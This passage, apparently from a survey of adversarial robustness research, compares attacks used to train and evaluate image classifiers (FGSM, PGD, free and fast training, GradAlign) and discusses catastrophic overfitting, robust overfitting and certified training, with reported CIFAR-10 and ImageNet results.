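Each sign means that something is wrong with the attack, because an attacker with more information, more steps or a larger perturbation limit should never do worse. The absence of these signs doesn't show that the attack is sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat a network that showed none of the signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list can't support this conclusion, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

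An attack that succeeds with an unlimited budget can still miss errors close to the input, because the gradient may lead to an error that isn't the nearest one. In the one-input example, the margin to the right of zero is −0.1 + 0.5t, which becomes positive once t exceeds 0.2. With a budget of 0.3, PGD from the original input moves right and finds an error, so the attack passes the third and fifth checks. With a budget of 0.1, it still moves right and misses the error on the left.

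More steps reveal errors in networks such as the one with excessive weight decay, where the attack was approaching an error but ran out of steps. They don't help where the gradient is zero or the attack has already reached a local maximum. Checking the loss as well as the accuracy is therefore useful. If both stop changing, more steps of the same kind are unlikely to help, though this may be because the attack is stuck.

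More restarts help if some random starts lie in a region from which the gradient leads to an error. Restarts exposed thousands of errors per 10,000 images on the logit-pairing networks. But a thousand restarts would mostly fail in the same way against the threshold filters, because nearly every start under the L2 budget lies on the flat part of the loss.

Gradient-free attacks are the most direct check for gradient masking because they can cross flat regions and kinks. But they search less efficiently, so their results are informative only when they beat the gradient attack. The CURE network's accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA and 41.1% under PGD, and the two attacks ended at similar margins on most images in a batch of 1,000. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take this as evidence against masking. It is good evidence that PGD didn't miss many errors that are easy to find without gradients, but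 both attacks could have missed the same harder ones.

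## Whether adversarial training needs the strongest inner maximizer

Measuring a network's robustness requires the strongest attack available, because every error the attack misses makes the network look safer than it is. Training instead needs perturbations whose weight gradients lead to a robust network, and these may not have to be the worst perturbations in the box. Haldar and Song assume that a network's robustness corresponds directly to the strength of the attack used in training. Experiments support this only partly. Training on a very weak attack can produce no robustness at all, but some one-step methods come within a percentage point of PGD training.

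### Networks trained on FGSM examples

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network on unmodified pictures, on FGSM examples and on seven-step PGD examples:

| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified pictures | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

FGSM training left the network with no robustness to PGD. The network also classified FGSM examples more accurately than unmodified images, so the perturbations must have been helping it. This can happen because the attacker uses the true label to compute the gradient, and the resulting pattern can reveal that label. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking and attribute it to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. They found that with smaller perturbation limits, FGSM examples are often close to PGD examples and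 are reasonable to train on.

These results favour a stronger training attack, but Mądry and colleagues did not use the strongest one they had. They ran PGD from one random start per image and argued that more starts would bring no benefit, since each image gets a new start on every pass over the data. In the earlier one-input example, a random start finds the error with probability 1/4, so the chance that 20 passes all miss it is only 0.3%. The argument is weaker for errors that are harder to reach. If one start in a hundred finds an error, the chance that 200 passes all miss it is 13%. The weights also change between passes, so PGD searches a different loss surface each time.

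### Free and fast adversarial training

Seven-step PGD training takes eight gradient computations per weight update. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes one, because a single backward pass through the network can produce the gradients for both the weights and the input. For each batch of pictures, the trainer repeats these steps m times:

1. Compute both gradients at the current perturbation.
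2. Move the perturbation by ε along the sign of the input gradient, and clip it to the box.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient.

Each batch starts from the previous batch's perturbation. To keep total computation close to that of ordinary training, the trainer makes m times fewer passes over the data. The attack is always slightly out of date, because each new perturbation is computed from a gradient at the weights before the latest update.

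Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, noticed that free training, unlike FGSM training, starts from a nonzero perturbation. There is no reason to expect a perturbation made for one batch to suit the next, so they suspected that any nonzero start would work. Their method draws a random point in the box, takes one signed gradient step of size α and clips the result. Each update requires two gradient computations.

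They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts. Two general techniques, 16-bit arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls over a short run, sped up training for all the networks below.

| Training method | No attack | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12 |
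| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. They base this on a comparison with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different architecture under a weaker attack. In the fairer comparison in the last row of the table, PGD training is 4.6 points ahead but takes almost six times as long.

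Wong and colleagues used an exact solver to confirm that one-step training can produce real robustness. They trained small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3 and verified them at 0.1, where exact robust accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training with a random start and 96.7% after PGD training. The solver couldn't finish at 0.3, where accuracy under PGD was 88.77% and 89.90%, respectively, so the exact comparison covers perturbations only up to a third of the training budget.

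On ImageNet at 4/255, fast training reached 30.18% accuracy under PGD in 12 hours, while free training reached 31.08% in 52 hours.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table result from a sudden collapse that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training first makes the network more robust, but then its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero within a few passes over the data, or even one.

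*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked this collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above that under FGSM. FGSM was therefore almost as good a maximizer as PGD while training worked, and it became a bad one because training changed the network.

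To measure this change, they define gradient alignment as

E[ cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ]

where η is a random point in the box. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the gradient is constant throughout the box, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the exact maximum. In the one-input example, the slope is positive on three quarters of the interval and negative on the rest, so the alignment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. During the collapse of the ResNet-18, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.

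Collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with a perturbation radius of 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Most of its ReLU units were off on an unmodified image, but slight random noise switched nearly half of them on.

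The gradients with and without noise then pass through different units. Suppose 10 of 1,000 equally weighted units are on for the original picture and 500 are on after adding noise, with 5 units on in both cases. The cosine is 5/√(10 · 500), or about 0.07. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the Laplace filter to zero, the alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't identify individual filters that caused the collapse.

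Two later papers look at what the network learns rather than at its gradients. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a trigger pattern hidden in the input. This comparison fits the observation that FGSM perturbations can make pictures easier to classify. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with a loss of gradient alignment.

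### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the box, while plain FGSM produces only corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every perturbation in PGD training to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training doesn't need perturbations from the interior of the box.

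They argue instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. With a uniform start, a step of α and clipping, the mean squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

For α = 1.25ε, the square root of this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε = 8/255. For α = 2ε it is ε, the same as for plain FGSM, which fits the collapse at α = 16/255 in the table. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations because they stay closer to the original image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 45.35% robust accuracy for FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start, and 45.60% for the version with a random start.

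However, length can't be the whole explanation. *SORA* (2026) describes N-FGSM, a variant that uses larger noise and doesn't clip the result. Noise drawn from twice the range of the box already has a root-mean-square size of 1.15ε per pixel, which is larger than the whole FGSM step. Yet N-FGSM does better than the original random-start method in the controlled comparison below.

A random start also doesn't prevent the collapse, but only moves it to a larger perturbation budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 tests, it raised the largest budget at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. On ImageNet at 6/255, FGSM training collapsed after three passes with a random start but did not collapse without one. This is the opposite of what the CIFAR-10 results suggest, but they ran too few seeds on ImageNet to tell whether it was chance.

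### Training for gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to FGSM training proportional to one minus the gradient alignment. The penalty depends on the gradient's direction but not on its size. GradAlign needs the gradient at only one random point per image, whereas local linearity regularization searches the box for the point where the linear prediction is worst.

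GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, including 24/255 and 32/255, and in training runs of up to 200 passes. It also stabilized two-step PGD training, which collapses at large budgets without it. But penalizing a gradient requires differentiating through backpropagation, so training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified the method by aligning the network's scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then found they could drop the alignment and only add noise to the images.

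### Why training doesn't recover from a collapse

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights every 25 batches during FGSM training and found that its robustness collapsed over only 75 batches. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD while the current weights lost most of their robustness.

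Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, but accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. The true worst-case loss must have risen steeply, but the training loss hardly changed, so its gradient did almost nothing to push the weights back.

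Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than a set amount. This fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combines it with a one-step method that penalizes differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs of this method collapsed without the resets, and none did with them.

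The trainer still needs a fairly strong attack to decide when to reset. Accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse, so a check based on that attack would not have detected the collapse.

### Weaker attacks early in training

A strong attack can also stop a network from learning. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD examples, the networks ended up giving every picture the same label, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers. One likely reason is that perturbations can't affect a network that ignores its input. With ten classes, such a network can assign each a probability of 0.1 and guarantee a loss of 2.30. Training favours this constant output if the attacker can raise the loss above 2.30 for every useful classifier that training could find.

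In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021) studied how far an attack should converge at each stage of training. They measured convergence with a first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which in the L-infinity box equals the Frank–Wolfe gap. This gap is the largest further rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts within the box. They found that well-converged attacks improve robustness late in training, but that early on they are unnecessary and may reduce the final robustness. Their training method therefore starts with poorly converged attacks and gradually requires better convergence.

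FOSC can also be low at a poor local maximum, so the finding is about how long to run an attack and doesn't show how close the attack comes to the true maximum.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's measurements help explain why weak attacks are enough early in training. A randomly initialized ResNet-18 has a gradient alignment of about 0.85, so even FGSM achieves a large share of the possible increase in loss. They also prove that a randomly initialized one-layer network has an alignment of at least 0.5 if it has enough filters and image patches.

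Friendly adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, stops the attack on each picture soon after the predicted label changes. Suppose that on a two-class problem PGD could reach a margin of +3, where the cross-entropy is 3.05. Stopping at a margin of +0.1 gives a loss of only 0.74. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin falls from 0.95 to 0.52, so the picture also has less influence on the weight update.

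Stopping the attack early, but only after it finds an error, weakens it differently from taking fewer steps on every picture. A picture that the network still classifies correctly gets the full attack. Early stopping therefore lowers the measured loss without missing more errors, although the perturbations used for training can be much milder than the worst ones.

### Comparisons under the same training recipe

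Comparing training attacks is difficult when the networks also differ in architecture, training time or data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same architecture with more than 20 methods for 100 passes, without extra data. They kept the weights with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, so methods that collapsed late could still do reasonably well. These are some of their average results on CIFAR-10:

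| Training method | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 48.27% | 43.09% | 32 |
| Free | 48.83% | 44.34% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 52.87% | 47.99% | 94 |
| SSAT | 51.46% | 38.33% | 35 |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 43 |
| PGD | 46.31% | 44.33% | 116 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 54.17% | 50.49% | 117 |

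LIET, a one-step method that removes label information from the attack, comes within 0.5 points of the best PGD result in about 37% of the training time. On Tiny ImageNet, it is 0.1 points ahead. Pan helped develop LIET, so an independent replication would be useful. GradAlign saves only a fifth of the training time and is 2.5 points behind.

The last row is the fair comparison for the one-step methods, because Pan and Yao also averaged the weights for those methods. Averaging raised the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack by 6.2 points, more than any difference between PGD training and the better one-step methods. Much of the apparent advantage of a new training attack could therefore come from other differences in the training recipe.

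The ranking of training methods also depends on the evaluation attack. Under 50-step PGD, LIET appears 1.8 points more robust than PGD training with averaged weights, but under AutoAttack it is slightly less robust. SSAT, another one-step method, scores 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while PGD training drops by less than 4. Evaluating one-step methods only with PGD can therefore overstate their robustness.

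In Pan's later experiments with the same protocol, the one-step method with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over four runs, almost exactly the PGD result. On CIFAR-100, it reached 27.15%, compared with 26.90% for PGD training, in about half the training time.

Adding more steps to PGD training improves robustness little once the attack works. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues described earlier, going from 4 to 16 steps raised robust accuracy by 0.23 points. Their two-step training failed completely, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust network at the same budget with two steps of ε/2 and a different learning-rate schedule. The number of steps needed therefore depends on the other training settings.

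### Robust overfitting

A network can also lose robustness when the training attack works well. In robust overfitting, robustness gradually falls on test images while it keeps rising on the training images. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to zero on both training and test images.

Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network shows how much worse an adversarially trained network can do on test images than on training images. Its average cross-entropy on the PGD examples used in training was 0.0218. A misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, so the network could have misclassified at most about 3% of these examples. Yet under the same seven-step attack, it misclassified half of the test images. Because both figures come from the same attack, a weak attack can't explain the difference.

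The choice of attack may still be connected to robust overfitting. Training with BETA, which targets every wrong class, greatly reduced the late drop in test robustness, though BETA also searched much more than PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign kept FGSM training from collapsing, but test robustness still fell somewhat when they trained for more than 30 epochs. They conclude that the two kinds of overfitting need separate remedies.

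### Training on an overestimate

PGD can only underestimate the inner maximum. Certified training replaces it with a bound that can only be too high. For the one-input example, a simple interval bound adds the largest value of each term:

−0.1 + 0.5 · 0.1 + 4 · 0.05 = 0.15

The terms can't all reach these values at once, since one requires t = 0.1 and the other requires t = −0.1. The true largest margin is 0.05, but PGD from the original input reaches only −0.05. Training on the bound always accounts for this error, which PGD training from the original input can miss.

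However, certified training also penalizes errors that don't exist. With a budget of 0.07, the interval bound is +0.015, but the true largest margin is −0.055, so the input is safe. Training would then change the weights to remove the nonexistent error, possibly reducing accuracy elsewhere. In 2020, Wong and colleagues noted that certified defences still guaranteed less robustness than adversarial training achieved in tests.

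An overestimate is more useful when it is close to the true maximum. In the example, the bound is exact for a budget of 0.04 because the ReLU unit never switches on. Certified training encourages units to be stable in this way.

### Data and scale in the leading models

Much of the lead of the highest-ranked networks on the RobustBench leaderboard comes from factors other than a better maximizer. Pan and Yao report that leading models increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images, and their architectures and training schedules differ widely. In April 2026, two highly ranked CIFAR-10 networks had 66.56% and 68.94% accuracy under the best known attacks. The best ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's tests, trained without extra data, had 50.49%.

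This gap of 16 to 18 points is far larger than the differences between PGD and the best one-step methods in the controlled tests. The networks and training schedules also changed, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the data. Pan and Yao warn that generated images may resemble test images so closely that they inflate measured robustness.

Earlier work had also pointed to the importance of data and network size. Mądry and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 network ten times wider, which raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8% and its accuracy without an attack from 79.4% to 87.3%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote in 2020 that only methods using additional unlabelled data had improved on the robustness of standard PGD training.

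### When a one-step attack is enough

A one-step attack is enough when the loss stays nearly linear in the perturbation box throughout training, which is more likely when the budget is small. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, all the training methods did almost equally well at budgets up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

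Larger budgets require another way to keep the attack effective, such as an alignment penalty or suitable noise. Penalties on how much the scores change under attack can also work, though these may need resets as well. The limits found for one architecture and learning-rate schedule may not hold for another, so a trainer has to check the network with multi-step PGD during training.

If the check detects a collapse, the trainer can go back to earlier weights, but those may be far from fully trained. For plain FGSM at 8/255, Wong and colleagues recovered 38.86% robust accuracy by stopping early, but accuracy on unmodified images was only 71.14%, about 11 points lower than with seven-step PGD training.
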